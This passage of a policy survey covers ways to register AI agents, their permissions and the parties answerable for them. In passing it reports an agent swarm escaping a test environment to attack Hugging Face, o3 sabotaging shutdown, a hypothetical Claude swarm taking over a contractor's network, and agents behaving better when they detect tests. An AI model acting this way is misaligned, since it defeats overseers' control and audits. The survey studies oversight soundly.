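Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, compare command lines with MCP tools on 14 points. They favour MCP on nine, including access control and record-keeping, and the command line on three: setup, speed and how well models can already use the commands. In one example, an agent needs a list of European customers from a company database. If it uses the command line, it logs in as an administrator and so could delete the table. With MCP, it calls a database query tool, and the server keeps the password and allows only reading.

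Microsoft engineers make this argument without an experiment, and their assumptions favour MCP because they compare an unrestricted command line with a properly configured server. A company can also restrict a command line by running it inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and network rules. And a declared tool isn't necessarily narrow. Almost half of the servers that Li and colleagues scanned use system functions, and a tool called "run command" works as a command line. Even in the database example, the agent's own call includes the setting that makes the query read-only, so the protection depends on the server rejecting calls without it.

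The register should therefore record whether something outside the agent limits what each tool can do. For a command line, the entry should list the folders the agent can open in its container, the internet addresses it can reach and the passwords stored there. IntentCap can turn leases into limits of this kind, which the operating system then enforces. An agent in a container with one folder and no network is tightly limited, even though it can type any command.

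Descriptions of 80 declared tools can take up 55,000 tokens of a model's context window, so some gateways show the model just two tools, one for searching the catalogue and one for fetching a tool from it. This reduces the total to about 170 tokens. But the agent can still reach all 80 tools, so the ceiling has to list them all.

Agents are harder to limit when they use a browser. An agent using an employee's browser can do whatever the employee can do on any site where the browser is logged in, and a permission to click and type doesn't restrict this. AC4A can hide a payment button, but somebody has to write and update a settings file for each site, and anything missing from the file stays visible. Christodorescu and colleagues describe another approach, ceLLMate, which checks the messages the browser sends to websites. A message that places an order is easier to recognise than a click at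 a certain point on the screen, but this approach needs information from the site's developers.

A company can do much of this without special software by giving the agent its own browser profile, with a short list of allowed sites and separate accounts that have few rights. The ceiling is then the list of sites and what each account may do there. If the agent uses an employee's ordinary browser, the accurate entry is "anything this employee can do online". An overseer can learn little about likely harm from that entry, but can see that the agent needs close attention.

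### Ceilings that are too wide

A register could end up full of ceilings that permit almost everything, because companies have good reasons to set them too high. When a ceiling is too low, tasks fail and employees complain the same day, but an overly high one causes no trouble until there is an accident. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Asking people to approve each extension may not help much, since one company reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but such a high rate suggests that people rarely look closely.

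One reply is to use the log to lower ceilings. If the purchasing agent hasn't used a permission for three months, a program can propose removing it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest this for the baseline. They also suggest that a permission the agent leases in most tasks could become permanent if the owner agrees, but add that frequent use shows only that the agent needs the permission, not that holding it all the time is safe. Rarely used permissions also need care, because an agent may need to cancel a large order only once a year.

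Another is to divide the decision, as in the elastic design, where the agent's owner sets the envelope and the organisation's security staff decide which combinations to forbid. An owner who wants fewer interruptions can still set too wide an envelope, but one session still can't combine untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel unless the owner approves each such use separately. The alternative is to arrange a safe hand-off between sessions. Numerical limits also restrict what a wide envelope allows. Permission to pay suppliers is wide, but with a limit of $5,000 a day the company knows the most it can lose before somebody checks the account in the morning.

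An overseer can also discourage high ceilings by requiring the company to test the agent with everything its ceiling allows. Each unnecessary permission then means more testing, which gives the owner a reason to remove it before an accident happens. This would work better for the purchasing agent, whose ten tool servers someone can go through in an afternoon, than for a general assistant with a browser.

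A ceiling that is too high can still rule some things out, such as the purchasing agent paying from the payroll account. But for a general assistant that works through an employee's own accounts, the ceiling may rule out so little that the log is the only useful record of what the assistant did.

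## Registering instances and the parties that answer for them

A log helps an investigator only if each line shows which copy of an agent acted, and for whom. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a testing environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the research group METR then found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate and about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

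Hugging Face needed to know which company was responsible, and investigators needed to know which copies had taken part. An overseer could register each running instance or the party that answers for it. In this case, registering instances would require at least 1,200 entries, while registering the responsible party would require one.

### IDs for instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance. Its basic definition of an instance is one user's continuous session with a system, such as a chat. A new instance begins if the user regenerates a reply. Separate IDs help, for example, when an attacker hijacks one instance but not the others.

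An ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string like a serial number, and attributes, which can be any information useful to someone dealing with the instance. The purchasing agent's sub-agent might have these attributes.

| Kind of attribute | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Past incidents involving the sub-agent |
| Properties | Safety test results for the system |
| Context | The sub-agent's prompt and outside memory |
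| Relationships | A link to the purchasing agent that started it |

The deployer, meaning the organisation that runs the system for its users, would normally issue the ID. People who run a model on their own or rented machines would have to issue IDs themselves or do without.

The links between instances may be the most useful information to register. Suppose a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and the agent starts hundreds of others that each target one person. If each ID links back to the original agent, an investigator who catches one can find the rest. Existing identifiers can't do this because a user account doesn't distinguish between two agents working for the same user, an access token for one service doesn't identify the agent at another, and anyone can copy a system's name into a request.

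An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections largely prevent alteration, and a digital signature exposes forgery. To stop an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to another agent, the deployer must also tie the ID to the original agent's messages. The recipient still has to trust that the deployer filled in the attributes honestly.

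Chan and colleagues admit that their basic definition ignores memory that lasts beyond a session, and that they leave aside chains of deployers, in which one company modifies and resells a system that another runs. They also warn of privacy and security risks and are unsure how IDs would affect society more broadly, so they recommend limited experiments where agents can do a lot, such as in payments. They think services should still admit agents without IDs, though a payment service might limit how many requests those agents can make, so a register built on these terms would not cover every instance in use.

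### A signed chain from user to service

An instance ID doesn't by itself show that anyone authorised the agent to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in.

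The checks rely on digital signatures. A signer creates a signature with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The chain for the purchasing agent could work as follows.

1. The head of procurement logs in, and the company's identity service issues a signed statement of who has logged in.
2. The agent's deployer issues a signed ID for the agent.
3. The head of procurement signs a credential that refers to both documents. It allows this agent to order furniture from one online marketplace, up to $5,000, until 6 p.m.
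4. The agent presents the credential when it orders the chairs. The marketplace checks the signatures, the limit, the expiry time and whether this is the agent that the credential names.
5. The marketplace keeps the credential with the order, so it can later show who authorised the purchase.

People can already put a spending limit in an agent's prompt, but it works only if the agent follows it. If the limit is in the credential, the marketplace can enforce it too.

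A credential can also describe what an agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's account. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video that the agent can't process. The agent suggests a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

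Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that today's protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who bears legal responsibility or whether the authority was valid. For example, the head of procurement may have signed for a purchase that only the finance director could approve. With registration, the marketplace would at least know which person and company to ask.

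### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call this kind of link thin identity. It connects each act to a human principal, the person the agent acts for. Thick identity, which is harder to establish, means sorting AIs into lasting agents with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the agent itself.

They illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and works with a group of small Qwen models that examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The records list a version of Claude that nobody recognises, and the Qwen copies no longer exist. Thin identity would reveal who was behind the unknown agent, perhaps the homeowner,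 a company whose service the agents consulted, or a stranger.

Arbel and colleagues argue that finding this person will often not be enough. The law can hold Wal-Mart liable for a murder committed by an employee if Wal-Mart ordered the crime or carelessly failed to prevent it. But the law also punishes the employee, because the employee is usually best placed to prevent the crime. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent can't check every decision without losing the benefit of delegating.

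However, a penalty has to reach the right agent. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one deters neither, and the law should treat them as a single agent. Whether to count the twins as one agent or two therefore depends on how their goals are related, and the same would be true of copies of an AI.

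Shutdown tests by Palisade Research offer some evidence about how models regard their copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. That is possible, but the new wording also made the shutdown sound more serious, which alone could have changed the models' behaviour.

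### Six difficulties in counting agents

Arbel and colleagues list six reasons why it is hard to say where one AI agent ends and another begins.

- **Swarms.** If an agent starts twenty copies of itself to share a task, they could be one agent or twenty-one.
- **Cooperation across models.** The purchasing agent may run on one company's model and its sub-agent on another's. Counting by model would separate two programs that work as one.
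- **Gradual replacement.** Over a year an agent may get a new model, a new prompt and new memories. As with the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time, no single step clearly ends the old agent. EU law has a similar problem with systems.
- **Rapid creation and deletion.** Some instances exist for a minute and others for years, so it is hard to find one rule that suits both.
- **Copying.** Someone can copy only a model's weights, or also its prompt, or the whole conversation so far. If two copies each inherit a different part of the original's memory, it is unclear which one continues the original.
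- **Limits on observation.** Researchers can't reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from behaviour. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Most of these difficulties matter much less for thin identity. If one company answers for all twenty-one copies, an overseer can hold that company responsible without deciding how many agents there are.

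### The A-corp and its register

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to provide both kinds of identity. It is a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, and it could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their names. They would normally risk only what they had invested, as in an ordinary company, but courts could make them pay more if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it for fraud.

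The owner gives an AI manager a private key that lets it take any lawful action for the A-corp. The manager can issue tokens with narrower permissions to other AIs. In the home network story, one copy of Claude might be allowed to inspect settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.

Any act that carries an A-corp's valid credential would legally be the A-corp's own act, because the AIs inside it would have no separate legal identity. The A-corp could not argue, as a human employee's employer sometimes can, that the act was not part of the job. A supplier would therefore never need to know how many AIs were involved or whether it is dealing with the same AI today as yesterday.

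A public register would list each A-corp's number, owners and public keys, and could also list what each key allows. One of the purchasing agent's keys might cover contracts for office goods up to $10,000 until the end of the year, and another might cover only requests for prices. A supplier's software would check the agent's signature against the register in a fraction of a second, and an order above the key's limit would fail the check. Web browsers already check signatures the same way billions of times a day to verify websites.

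Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. Some agents will lie about who they are, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials. Money launderers prefer partners they can't identify, and other businesses may avoid checking because ignorance protects them from blame. Arbel and colleagues therefore argue that the law should eventually require agents to act in public through A-corps, and require businesses to check them. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

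### Would A-corps become coherent agents?

An A-corp register would establish thin identity by naming the owners. Arbel and colleagues also claim that A-corps would produce thick identity without anyone having to measure an AI's goals. Their argument has five steps.

1. Whatever its goal, an AI agent needs resources, above all computing power.
2. Agents will hold these resources through A-corps, where courts can take them away.
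3. An AI manager will give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals, because the law offers it no remedy if they misuse those powers.
4. Some managers will choose badly. Their A-corps will waste their money, lose their computing power and close.
5. The A-corps that survive will act as if each had one coherent set of goals, so fines and damages will influence them.

Suppose a copy of Claude instructed to book a flight to Istanbul controls an A-corp, and another copy, instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for access. The first copy can't be sure whether the second is a partner or a rival. It might first let the second copy look up the price of a car to the airport, then grant more access if that goes well.

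The second step is doubtful because agents can get resources in other ways. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face without owning anything, presumably using computers that OpenAI was paying for. Arbel and colleagues reply that sellers of computing power would prefer customers with enforceable contracts. That preference would make it harder for an unregistered agent to buy computing power, but it wouldn't hinder an agent that steals it or whose owner pays for it.

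An A-corp's money also ultimately belongs to its human owners, who can withdraw it. A fine would still matter to an agent whose goal is its assigned task, since the purchasing agent can't buy chairs without a budget. A fine may matter less to an agent with other goals, the kind thick identity is supposed to control, unless the agent can spend some of the money on those goals. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that owners would not naturally allow such spending, but suggest that the owners of a successful A-corp might allow it as a form of salary.

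They also admit that AIs may not know their own goals, let alone those of another company's model, so they rely on the fourth step to remove badly organised A-corps. But an A-corp can do serious harm before it closes, and an owner can keep a bad one going by putting in more money. Competition also rewards solvency more directly than lawfulness, so an A-corp that profits from undetected fraud would survive.

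Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. It can help show whether a single model reacts to penalties, but not whether a group of AIs sharing one bank account would settle on shared goals. The case for using A-corps to find owners is therefore much stronger than the case for using them to count agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for such entities, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. If passed, these laws may provide a test.

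### Three other registration schemes

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a three-tier register kept on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds a set of defined attributes, and in return the law gives the agent's registration certain protections. For full registration, someone must also post a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the agent causes a loss, and adopt a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

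Werbach expects these records to support an insurance market that would sustain the system without government mandates. That could work for businesses whose customers demand insurance. It would do less about people with the most to hide, for the reasons Arbel and colleagues give against voluntary registration. They also advise against using a blockchain for A-corps, because people developed blockchains to avoid government involvement and preserve anonymity.

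Hadfield and colleagues describe a design that came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. An agent registers with a third party, which links it to a responsible person or company and issues a pseudonymous identifier. Other parties can trace the identifier through the registry if they need to. A separate profile contains the agent's bill of materials, its principal, its permissions and who approved them. A seller could ignore all of this for a small purchase and ask for much more before a large transfer. The scheme would need no new law or government body.

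This profile would combine several units that an overseer could register separately. It would also have to track the ancestry of agents that people copy or merge, and work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Hadfield and colleagues set these requirements but don't specify how to meet them.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI reported its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would let people use agents of their choice on large online platforms. It would also create a registry "for trusted AI agents", run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

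The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would register providers rather than individual agents. Anyone who operates or offers the AI agents it covers, including people who run an agent only for themselves, would have to register before the agents use a platform's interface. The FTC may let providers register by declaring that they comply, and it or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers.

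Agents would have to keep real-time records of what they do. They could not pass a user's authority to an agent operated by another organisation unless the user had specifically agreed. A pattern of violations by a provider's agents would count against the provider, and the FTC could remove it from the register.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than expected, the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider could bear the loss. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that prerequisites such as privacy and security protections were not yet in place when the draft appeared.

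### Twenty sub-agents that exist for one minute

Suppose the purchasing agent starts twenty sub-agents, each of which asks one supplier for the price of forty chairs and shuts down after a minute.

| Scheme | Entries | Record of the twenty sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Instance IDs (Chan and colleagues) | 21 | An ID for each, linked to the purchasing agent's |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Up to 21 | Identifiers and ancestry, if each sub-agent registers |
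| Werbach | 1 or 21 | Depends on whether a sub-agent counts as an agent |
| A-corp | 1 | Tokens in the A-corp's own log |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | 1, for the provider | Agents' records of their actions |

If the agent did this for all 500 of its monthly purchases, it would need 10,500 instance IDs a month, almost all for agents that no longer existed. Software could issue these IDs, but they belong in a log, as short-lived permissions do. The AI AGENT Act would probably not apply if the sub-agents emailed suppliers, because it covers only large platforms.

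Now suppose one sub-agent accepts an offer of 400 chairs and no longer exists by the time the supplier confirms the order. If the sub-agent had an instance ID, the supplier can quote it, and the company can find the conversation and check whether the other nineteen sub-agents made the same mistake. If it had also carried a delegation credential, the supplier could have seen that it was allowed only to ask for prices.

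Under the A-corp scheme, the acceptance would fail the supplier's check, so it should not bind the A-corp. If the manager had carelessly issued a token that allowed orders, the A-corp would have to pay for the 400 chairs. Either the company or its A-corp is responsible, so nobody has to find the sub-agent. But Arbel and colleagues require identifiable human owners, so the law would need a rule for which people to name when a company owns the A-corp.

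An entry for the responsible party does well on most of the six tests. It covers every sub-agent, lasts for years, takes little work to maintain and names someone to question, and a supplier can check it. But it fails the test of possible harm, because it stays the same when an agent attaches the payments server or gains the mailbox tool. Instance IDs fail that test for the opposite reason, since every harmless price request needs a new one. An A-corp's entry does better on this test if it lists the limits on each key, because a higher spending limit would then change the entry.

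### Privacy

A register that links every agent to a person could reveal what people buy, read and ask about. Pseudonymous identifiers reduce this risk. Arbel and colleagues compare them to credit cards, where the shop sees that a card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is. Hadfield and colleagues would let a neutral third party hold the sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm.

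Someone still holds the data, and Chan and colleagues warn that a breach could expose it to everyone. That would hardly matter for the purchasing agent, whose company puts its name on its orders anyway, but it would matter much more for someone whose agent reads about an illness. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want stricter ID requirements only for more consequential actions, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips.

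A registry also gains power over the agents that depend on it. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, notes that such agents can operate only while the registry recognises them. Competing registries and a right of appeal would help, but with several registries, someone harmed by an agent would have to find out which one held the right entry.

### Stolen credentials

A valid signature shows that someone had the key, but not that they were entitled to use it. Under the strict rule for A-corps, a thief with the main key could sign contracts that the A-corp would have to honour. Short-lived, narrow tokens limit the damage. Someone who stole a token from one of the twenty sub-agents could only ask for chair prices, and for no more than a minute.

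They don't protect the main key. The strict rule gives the A-corp a strong reason to guard that key, and it protects suppliers who checked the signature in good faith. The rule seems harsh if a software supplier was at fault for the theft. Lawmakers could soften it by ending the A-corp's liability once it reports a theft, as long as suppliers learn of the report quickly. The draft AI AGENT Act would require a similar reporting channel for users who withdraw an agent's authority.

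### Owners who are hard to reach

The owner named in the register may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Arbel and colleagues give this as a reason to make the A-corp itself liable, since a victim could then claim its assets without finding the owner. But limited liability gives owners a reason to keep few assets in the A-corp. A minimum capital requirement or Werbach's surety bond would help, because both set money aside before anything goes wrong.

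An owner may also register under a false name, so the registry has to verify identities, because a provider's own declaration would not. An agent with no owner, or with a criminal one, is unlikely to register, so no one can find it through the register. The register can still make such an agent's work harder if banks and sellers of computing power deal only with registered agents, though Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrency.

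### Software as a legal actor

Giving legal standing to an entity run by AI could let people shift blame to software. Blycha and colleagues recount that when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. With an A-corp, the argument might partly succeed, because the owner would not automatically be liable for the A-corp's debts.

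Arbel and colleagues answer that owners would remain liable for harm they ordered or carelessly caused, and that lawmakers could remove limited liability if owners abused it. They add that an A-corp doesn't require anyone to believe that AIs have feelings, just as an ordinary company doesn't require anyone to believe that companies do. This second point deals with the worry about treating software as a person, but whether owners could escape blame would depend on how strictly courts applied the exceptions to limited liability.

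The law can hold people responsible for AI agents without creating a new legal entity. Hadfield and colleagues note that existing law on injuries, property and companies can already apply to the people behind an agent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others to place legal duties on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Blycha and colleagues would register AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company.

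A register of that kind seems sufficient for the purchasing agent, because the company is easy to find, can pay for a mistaken order and can limit what its agent does. An A-corp would add more where the owner is out of reach or can't control the agent, but such owners are also the least likely to register one voluntarily.

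## When a change needs a new entry

The purchasing agent's tools can change several times in a morning, though the company responsible for it may stay the same for years. An overseer therefore needs a rule for when a change makes an entry out of date. Under the strictest rule, any change to the agent's configuration makes the entry invalid. A looser rule keeps the entry valid while the agent stays within a declared range. An overseer can also give each agent, tool server and data store its own entry and record how they connect, so that a change affects only the entries for the parts involved.

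### A new entry for every change

To apply the strict rule, a company needs a quick way to tell whether two configurations are the same. It can write out each configuration in a fixed format, including the model version, the prompt, every tool description and every limit, and compute a hash of the result, called the configuration digest. Even moving a comma in the prompt changes the digest. The digest doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters, and it can't reflect anything the company didn't write down, such as the program behind a remote tool.

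The rule is easy to automate but can require many entries. The purchasing agent has 49,152 possible configurations, while listing each model version, tool server and store once takes only 17 entries (3 + 10 + 4). A change to one part also affects many configurations at once.

| Change | Configurations affected | Component entries affected |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds an eleventh tool server | 49,152 new ones | 1 |
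| The mail server's operator rewrites a tool description | 24,576 | 1 |
| The company replaces one of the three model versions | 16,384 | 1 |

The agent will use only a small fraction of these configurations, so the company could register each one when it first occurs. That keeps the list shorter, but the company may then have to register a new entry in the middle of a purchase. The company could also compute the digest from the servers the agent may attach, instead of those currently attached, so that attaching the payments server wouldn't change the digest. This is a step towards a declared range.

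### A claim with an expiry date

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, makes the digest one part of a "conformance claim". The claim states that an agent's failure rate is below a certain level for a certain mix of work, and it is valid only for a limited time. For the purchasing agent it might contain the following terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration digest | The exact model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits | 5f20… |
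| Declared mix | The share of each kind of situation the agent will face | 80% orders under contract, 20% orders from new suppliers |
| Failure threshold | The level the average failure rate must stay below | 5% |
| Certification level | The highest accepted chance of passing an agent that doesn't meet the threshold | 2.5% |
| Monitoring level | The highest accepted chance of a false alarm during use | 5% |
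| Horizon | The number of tasks after which the claim expires | 6,000, about a year of purchases |
| Fallback | What takes over when the claim ends | An employee places the orders |

The claim also specifies the permissible policies for running the agent. It ends when monitoring raises an alarm, the digest no longer matches, or the horizon passes.

With a 5% threshold and a 2.5% certification level, an auditor who checks 400 tasks can pass the agent only if it fails 11 or fewer. This limit of 2.75% is well below the threshold because an unfit agent could pass by luck.

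The declared mix matters because an entry can become wrong even when nobody has changed the agent. Suppose the agent fails on 2% of orders under contract and 12% of orders from new suppliers. With the declared mix, the average is 4%, as the entry claims. If new suppliers come to account for half the orders, the average rises to 7%, although the digest stays the same.

deVadoss compares the claim to a standard airworthiness certificate, which stays effective only while maintenance follows the rules. If a regulation required such claims, an owner who kept running an agent past its expiry would be breaking a filed duty. Under American negligence law, a court might then not need to ask whether the owner had acted reasonably.

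### What the simulations found

deVadoss derives five results about these claims and illustrates them with synthetic data. No language model or working system took part, and deVadoss designed the simulations after drafting the results. The figures therefore show what follows from the chosen assumptions, and they don't measure how real agents or owners behave.

Owners have a reason to declare an easier mix than the agent faces. In the simulation, doing so raised an unfit agent's chance of certification from 0.2% to 45.7%. A penalty based on the gap between the declared and actual mix brought the overall rate of such certifications back to 0.2%, once its weight was ten times the value of being certified. No finite penalty makes every owner perfectly honest, but quadrupling it halves the upper limit on the extra failures that a misleading declaration can hide. Someone outside the company, such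 as a cloud provider with its own logs, also has to be able to see the actual mix.

An agent may also recognise a test and behave better during it. deVadoss considers an agent with a true failure rate of 6% that makes 60% fewer errors whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, it has a 74% chance of wrongly passing. The proposed remedy is a sealed audit, in which the auditor secretly picks a random set of upcoming real tasks before work starts. The auditor also publishes a cryptographic commitment to the choice, which hides it but prevents the auditor from changing it later. Somebody judges the results afterwards. The agent can't tell which tasks count, so its chance of wrongly passing falls to 0.2%.

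Another result is that an ordinary audit can miss failures in rare situations. Suppose one kind of order makes up 1% of the agent's work, and the agent fails on 15% of those orders and 2% of everything else. An ordinary audit of 400 tasks would still pass the agent 85% of the time. To certify the rare kind of order separately, the auditor would need about 31,200 tasks in total, which would take more than five years at 500 purchases a month.

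Statistics that count only an agent's failures can also mislead, because they leave out the cost of the fallback. Suppose a wrong order costs $100, and having an employee handle an order costs $25. If the agent's failure rate rises to 20% and the employee's is 1%, switching to the employee saves $19 per order in mistakes but adds $25 in labor, so reported failures fall while the company is $6 worse off per order.

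Every new entry needs another test, and each test could pass an unfit agent. deVadoss simulated 24 renewals in a row. In the harder version, the unfit configurations failed 5% of the time, exactly at the threshold.

| How strict each test is | Fit configurations that passed | Runs with at least one false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted error halves at every renewal | 21% | 1% |
| Accepted error stays at 5% | 94% | 23% |
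| Accepted error comes from an allowance that grows after a pass and shrinks after a failure | 92% | 34% |

deVadoss treats this as a trade-off and leaves the choice to policymakers. Halving gives the strongest guarantee but fails most fit configurations. The allowance limits the proportion of passes that are false, which deVadoss says is arguably what a regulator cares about. The constant test gives no such guarantee across renewals. In this simulation, though, it did slightly better than the allowance on every measure, including the proportion of false passes. When the unfit configurations failed 8% of the time, none of the approaches passed them often enough to matter.

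The strict rule is hard to combine with this kind of testing. At 500 purchases a month, auditing 400 real purchases takes more than three weeks, but the purchasing agent and its sub-agent had at least four configurations in one morning. The company could test with invented purchases instead, but the agent might recognise that they are invented.

deVadoss would treat any change to the digest as a substantial modification under EU law. That goes well beyond the AI Act, which generally excuses changes the provider foresaw and assessed. For an agent that changes this often, the digest is more useful as a label on each logged action than as a trigger for renewal.

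### Staying within a declared range

With a declared range, the owner states in advance which changes an entry allows. A permission ceiling sets such a range for permissions, and a range can also cover models, data, the mix of work and measured results.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives a formal version for individual actions, called a delegation envelope. An action falls inside the envelope if it passes four checks. Roughly, it must match what the user meant (semantic), rest on enough evidence (evidentiary), follow the required procedure (procedural) and have the organisation's authority behind it (institutional). The agent may act freely inside the envelope and must ask at the boundary. Outside it, the agent must hand the matter over or do nothing.

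Requests written in ordinary language have to be interpreted, so it is often uncertain whether an action passes. A second version of the envelope requires a minimum probability that all four checks pass, and this minimum can rise with the severity of the action. The purchasing agent might need a 90% probability to request a price and 99% to pay a deposit.

A register needs a range that somebody can check afterwards. The purchasing agent's might look like this.

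| Part | Declared range | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any version that passes the company's purchasing test | Version used at each step, and the test result |
| Tools | Tools with reviewed descriptions, and new servers only if they just read delivery information | Hash of every tool description given to the model |
| Data | No store of employees' personal details | Each store searched, and a hash of each document read |
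| Payments | Office budget only, up to $5,000 a day | Account, recipient, amount and the day's total |
| Sub-agents | Up to 20 at once, with mail tools only | Parent, permissions, start and end of each |
| Mix of work | Up to 20% of orders from new suppliers | Type of each order |
| Failures | Below 5% | Independent judgements of a random sample of orders |

The agent's host or a gateway should write this log, because an agent that writes its own could leave things out. Numbering the lines makes a missing one easy to spot. The log should include refused requests too, since a rise in refusals may mean the range no longer fits the work or that somebody is trying to manipulate the agent. All copies of the agent should also share one running total for each limit. If two copies each check only their own payments against the $5,000 limit, together they can spend $10,000.

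Most of these checks are quick, but a rising failure rate can take a long time to detect. In deVadoss's simulation, a jump from 2% to 20% triggered an alarm after 55 tasks on average. A rise to 8% triggered one in only 45% of runs, and in those runs it took 490 tasks on average. If somebody judged every order the purchasing agent placed, those delays would be about three days and a month. If the company judged one order in ten, they would be roughly ten times as long.

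### Separate entries with links

A linked register would have 18 entries for the purchasing agent, one for the agent and 17 for its parts, along with 17 links. If another department builds an agent from the same parts, the company adds one more entry and its links. When the mail server changes, someone updates its entry once, and the links show which agents use the server.

The links need their own details. A link recording that the agent uses the payments server is much more informative if it also gives the account and the daily limit. Separate entries don't show whether the parts are safe together, so somebody still has to check combinations.

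Google Cloud and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, both offer registries that work partly in this way, and InfoQ (2026) notes that Microsoft does too. These are products for customers, not a form of public oversight. AWS (2026) called its registry a "private, governed catalog" when announcing its general release in August. Each customer decides which systems to include and who can see the entries.

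| | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| What has its own entry | Agents, MCP servers, endpoints, skills | Agents, MCP servers, gateways, skills, custom resources |
| Links between entries | Yes, if the customer declares them | Planned |
| What the registry finds by itself | Google's own agents and tool servers, and others on supported Google services | Agents and gateways on AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents |
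| What the customer must add | Outside agents, tool servers and endpoints, the customer's own skills, and links | Everything else |
| When an outside server changes a tool | The customer uploads a new tool list | The customer starts a new synchronisation |

Google calls its links bindings. According to Google Cloud's *Manage bindings*, a binding connects an agent to another agent, an MCP server or an endpoint, and can specify which credentials the agent uses there and what those credentials allow. With bindings, developers don't have to write connection details into an agent's code. A developer who writes them in anyway can presumably connect without a binding, so the register may be missing some connections. ADK, Google's kit for building agents, also lets agents look up tool servers and other agents in the registry while they run.

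Automatic registration doesn't always produce a full entry. On some Google services, a developer has to label a program as an agent before the registry will include it. According to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents*, the registry can read an agent's skills if the agent follows Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents. For other agents, it can't fill in the address, identity or skills. It also doesn't automatically inspect outside tool servers. Google Cloud's *Register MCP servers* tells customers to upload a file of at most 10 kilobytes describing the tools, or to import the list if the server has a public address. If the server later gains a tool, the entry stays out of date until somebody replaces the list, according to Google Cloud's *Manage MCP servers and tools*.

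AWS's automatic detection can cover all of an organisation's accounts, though it needs a separate registry for each region. It links each record to the deployed program it came from, and deletes the record when somebody deletes that program. AWS says the detection can't distinguish a tool server from an agent that offers its services through MCP, so it labels both as agents. It copies a program's version number only once, so the record may still show version 1 when the program has reached version 9.

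Other changes do lead to a review. If an approved agent's protocol, address or login method changes, the registry creates a draft for approval and keeps the old version visible in the meantime. For outside tool servers, AWS's *Synchronize records from external sources* describes how the registry can fetch the current tool list when a user asks, after which the record goes back to draft. AWS's launch post, *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, which appears on the website of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, says an approved record also goes back to draft when a publisher edits it. AWS thus applies something like the strict rule to individual records, though customers can switch on automatic approval.

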